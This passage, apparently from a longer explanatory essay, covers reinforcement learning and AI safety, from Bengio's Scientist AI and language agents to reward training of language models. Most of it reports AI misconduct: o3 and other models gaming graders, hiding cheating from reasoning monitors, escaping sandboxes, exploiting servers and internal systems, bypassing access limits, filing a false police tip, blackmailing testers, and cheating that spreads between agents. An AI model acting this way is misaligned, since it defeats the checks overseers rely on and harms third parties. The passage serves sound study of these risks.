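The chess example shows that a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could ask it which of a thousand plans was most likely to succeed and then carry out that plan. The design might still prevent accidents in which a system pursues a goal nobody gave it, which is the main danger in the arguments of Turner and Cohen. It would do much less to stop people from deliberately using it as a planner. Bengio also calls for regulation.

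Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. Its team page for Cohen, *Michael Cohen*, describes his search for agents for which the assumptions of his own argument don't hold, and reports "some success". His Boxed Myopic AI is an earlier design of this kind. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximises only the rewards that arrive before the door opens. It might understand the outside world well, but nothing it did there could earn it any reward. This design also prevents the agent from working directly in the outside economy, where most developers want their agents to be.

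## Whether language models trained by reward carry the same risk

Language agents are already used in the economy to write software, search the web and fill in forms. In 2023, when the models inside them had been trained only lightly by reward, two philosophers argued that such agents were a safer route to general AI than reinforcement learning agents. Companies have since trained such models heavily by reward, so the argument now has to apply to a different kind of system.

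### The case for language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes a language agent as a language model connected to files of ordinary sentences. These sentences serve as the agent's goals, beliefs, plans and observations, and a program determines when the model receives them. The paper's main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each agent starts with a written biography. An agent records what it observes, uses the model to pick out important memories, and writes a plan for each day. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

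They argue that this design avoids three problems of reinforcement learning:

- Nobody has to turn the goal into a score. An agent told to put a red Lego block on a blue one would not flip the red block over, because its language model knows that this isn't stacking.
- The goal keeps its meaning in new conditions. An agent told to open chests would stop collecting keys once it had enough.
- People can read the agent's goals and plans, and a weaker AI system could check each plan before the agent acts.

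Later evidence weakens the point about keys, since the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes fetched a useless key, apparently out of habit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate the size of the benefit with estimates by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Assuming that someone builds general AI, he gives a probability of 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability, 0.65 that some systems then meet conditions in which they seek power, 0.4 that this grows until humanity permanently loses control, and 0.95 that the result is an existential catastrophe:

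$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

They think language agents greatly reduce the first and third probabilities and moderately reduce the second. If that means dividing by ten and by two, the total becomes

$$0.04 \times 0.325 \times 0.04 \times 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

The risk falls from 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% with milder cuts of a half and a quarter. The result depends heavily on the size of the cuts, which are judgements rather than measurements.

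The philosophers also considered whether a future language model might develop its own goals and secretly build them into a plan, such as one for a Valentine's Day party. They replied that the model has no information that its answers are steering an agent, that its weights don't change during use, and that any long-term scheme would have to be stored in a memory people can read. The first reply no longer holds, because developers now train models on the same kind of tool-using task that agents carry out.

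Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case also depends on a language agent's written reasoning reflecting what drives its behaviour. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a hint in the prompt sometimes led models to argue for an answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents would not receive biased prompts, and reported that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But a working agent reads web pages, test results and messages from other agents, and any of these can contain a hint.

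They foresaw that language agents might struggle with skills that take practice, which would push companies towards reinforcement learning. They suggested limiting reward training to separate modules for narrow skills, but companies instead applied it to the language model itself.

### From human ratings to long tasks

Reward training first entered chatbots through human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices, using the same formula that Brown and Young applied to maze agents. The language model then learns to write answers $y$ with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

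$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A larger penalty weight $\beta$ keeps the language model closer to what it learned from text. Dreamer 4 uses a similar penalty to stay close to recorded play. Ratings can also be exploited, since an answer that flatters the rater can score better than an honest one.

OpenAI's o1 brought a second kind of reward to prominence in 2024, in which software instead of a human rater scores solutions to mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. In a simple version of the method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong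 one has −0.25. Training makes every token in a correct solution more likely, even those in a false start that the model later abandoned.

Developers then extended this training to long tasks with tools. The model writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and the reward depends on whether the finished program passes tests. The task is structured like an episode of a game, and the coding agent learns from the results of its own actions, much as SIMA 2 did in its virtual worlds.

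### Brandes's warning and the replies

Brandes objected to this change in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (December 2024). He opposed "open-ended" reinforcement learning, which makes a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. He accepted training on human ratings, which he thought mostly taught a model to use its existing abilities helpfully. He also accepted agents made by combining many calls to a text predictor.

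A text predictor is trained on a separate target for each token, so its training does little to encourage preparation for later ones. When a reward depends on the whole answer, training makes early tokens that contribute to later success more likely, and Brandes concluded that this teaches planning and strategy. Like Silver and Sutton, he thought reward would push models past human ability more than imitation does. He also argued that people could no longer trust a model's written reasoning, because training would favour any text that led to a correct answer, including text with useful information hidden in it.

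One reader agreed about the danger but saw almost no chance that companies would stop. The reader also pointed out that rewarding correct answers is different from rewarding a system for getting things done in the world. Brandes accepted the distinction but worried that training on real-world tasks would soon follow.

Another reader, a machine-learning researcher, thought reward training could make models safer at a given level of ability. In the reader's example, a large and a small model both learn to find remainders, such as the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5. The large model learns to give the answer at once, through calculations nobody can see. The small one can't do that, but reward training teaches it to work through the problem in writing. Both end up equally accurate, but people can inspect only the small model's method. Developers could change a written step to see whether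 the answer changes, or reword the reasoning partway through to destroy any code hidden in the wording.

Brandes replied that it was a mistake to hold ability constant. He considered the weakness of pure text predictors an advantage, since slower progress would benefit society. He also noted that a model can reason in writing without open-ended reward training. The researcher agreed that reward training makes a given model riskier, but doubted that text predictors would ever be good at long chains of reasoning.

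Brandes and the researcher were comparing reward training with different alternatives. Brandes's case is stronger if the alternative is a weaker AI system, and the researcher's is stronger if the alternative is an equally capable model without readable reasoning.

### How much a reward can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information the two kinds of training provide, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Once a model has learned to predict most of a text, each new token carries only about 3 bits. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for an entire episode. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

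$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Learning whether the model succeeded gives an average of 1 bit of information when it succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. The table divides this information by the number of tokens the model has to process to get it.

| Training signal | Information per token |
|---|---|
| Next token, at the start of training | At most 16 bits |
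| Next token, for most of training | About 3 bits |
| Pass or fail after 10,000 tokens of reasoning | At most 0.0001 bits |
| Pass or fail after a task of 1 million tokens | At most 0.000001 bits |

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that rewards for partial success could raise them. A bit of information about whether a plan worked may also be more useful than a bit about the wording of an internet comment. He suspects that reward training greatly improves the skills it targets but does little for others. DeepMind's early Atari agents, for example, became superhuman at one game without getting better at others.

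Companies rarely publish how they divide their training compute between text prediction and reward. For the first reasoning models, in 2024, reward training probably took around 1% of the total. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested reward training's share had reached about half.

Rewards carry little information, so a language model trained by reward probably still gets most of its knowledge from text. But even a small amount of reward could change how the model uses that knowledge. A text predictor can already write like an honest programmer or a dishonest one, and choosing between them takes one bit. In principle, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one character from a million, though real training is far less efficient than that.

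### Reward hacking by models that know better

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes manipulated the scoring of its tasks instead of doing the work. In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its code found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a feature needed to time the work properly.

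An early version of o3 cheated in a similar way in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could see the whole scoring program. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR probably missed some cases, because it looked for cheating by examining runs with unusually high scores and using another model to flag suspicious ones.

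The CoastRunners boat could not have known that its designers wanted it to finish the race. When METR asked o3 whether the plan for the graphics program fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also added different sentences to the instructions for another task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the results:

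| Addition to the instructions | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A difference of ten percentage points is only two runs, so the small differences mean little. But the results contradict the idea that a clear written goal solves the problem of a faulty reward. Because o3 earned no reward during these tests, METR thinks the cheating was probably a habit it learned in training.

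METR considered the behaviour fairly harmless at the time because it was easy to spot. Newer models still do it. Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often in one set of software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Evidence from studies is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more overall.

Rogero also describes a July 2026 experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research that is relevant to Turner's dispute with Cohen about whether reward becomes the goal. The researchers taught o3 what users, developers and an automatic grader each preferred, then tested cases in which human instructions conflicted with the grader. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as its reward training progressed. The result supports Cohen's view for at least one language model,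 though preferring a grader's standards falls far short of seizing control of the grader.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack, by cheating on programming tests, also became much more likely to misbehave in other ways, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. According to Rogero's summary, later training on human ratings removed the problem from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. It still learned to cheat but became less likely to misbehave in other ways. Nobody fully understands why, and later research has found gaps in the protection.

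Anthropic followed this with a larger test, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It trained a model of its powerful Opus class on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. Researchers then tested it in simulations of recent security incidents, with another language model simulating the computer systems. The trained model tended to break out of its restricted environment and attack other organisations' systems. In other tests, it was willing to tamper with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree in the security simulations.

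The comparison with the earlier version makes the experiment good evidence that faulty rewards can produce broad misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much such rewards contribute in ordinary training, because Anthropic deliberately selected the worst environments. But these faults also get into production. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. It had also undone three days of training on another model that had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

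Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of its models' misbehaviour. It found that training models to behave well can substantially reduce reward hacking, so the risk depends heavily on which behaviours developers reward.

### Incidents on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking security tests, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left them connected. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

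In separate tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, which had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The normal safeguards against hacking were off in both sets of tests.

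Less severe cases arose outside security testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee required to access data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web tool. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up example tasks for web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

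Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The XLand agents were persistent too, but XLand contained no people they could harm. The university case resembles instrumental behaviour on a small scale, since access to the server was useful only for finishing the calculation. The police tip looks more like confusion about what was real. Anthropic judged the impact of the October cases to be minimal. It gives examples rather than a rate, so we can't tell from them how common such actions are.

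The most serious episode involved OpenAI's models. Rogero reports that they exploited an internal software system for over two months during training, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. Soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Because the earlier hacking happened during training, the rewards may have reinforced it.

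### Cheating that spreads between agents

A language model can also learn to cheat without any change to its weights. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. It could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

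When working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

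The habit also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

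Honest warnings helped when the cheat had not been accepted. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and only 2 after two warnings. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also supplies a working method. Both explanations rely on a model's ability to follow examples in its context, which models already learn from text prediction. The experiments did not compare models before and after reward training, so they can't show how much reward contributed. They do weaken the claim that readable shared memory makes language agents safe, since the cheating in these teams spread through the shared record.

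### What still separates the two kinds of system

Byrnes credits human text for much of the decent behaviour of today's chatbots. Training on that text also lets them understand instructions that the CoastRunners boat could not. But o3's cheating shows that a model can understand an intention and still ignore it, and human text contains bad examples too. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that after Claude blackmailed people in test scenarios, Anthropic traced the behaviour to online writing that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The company says newer models no longer do this. On balance, training on human text is still a reason to consider language models safer than game-playing agents.

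Language models have a clearer advantage in that people can read their reasoning. Bush and colleagues needed probes to find a Sokoban agent's plans, while METR built a classifier that could identify o3's cheating from its written reasoning. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries, and METR's reviewers confirmed that the reasoning it flagged was about reward hacking. Training can destroy this advantage. When researchers at OpenAI made such a monitor part of the reward, models under strong optimization pressure kept cheating but stopped writing about it. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning, but it discovered in 2026 that some training runs had done so by accident.

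Knowledge of people and institutions mostly increases the risk from language models. Unlike the game agents, a language model is trained on text about graders, monitors and passwords, so it comes much closer to meeting the assumptions of Cohen's argument. Anthropic has published case studies in which models altered records, hid a code change or tried to steer a human coworker. This knowledge also makes the models easier to instruct, but it gives them more ways to do harm when instructions fail.

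Faults in language models can also do more harm because the models are widely deployed. If a model cheated in 0.7% of tasks, as o3 did in METR's larger set, a million tasks a day would produce 7,000 cases of cheating daily, and every copy would share the same weakness. A game agent can fail just as often without affecting anyone outside the game. Wide use also gives developers more chances to find faults while they are still minor, provided that someone is looking. Claude's false tip reached the Philadelphia police site on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September.
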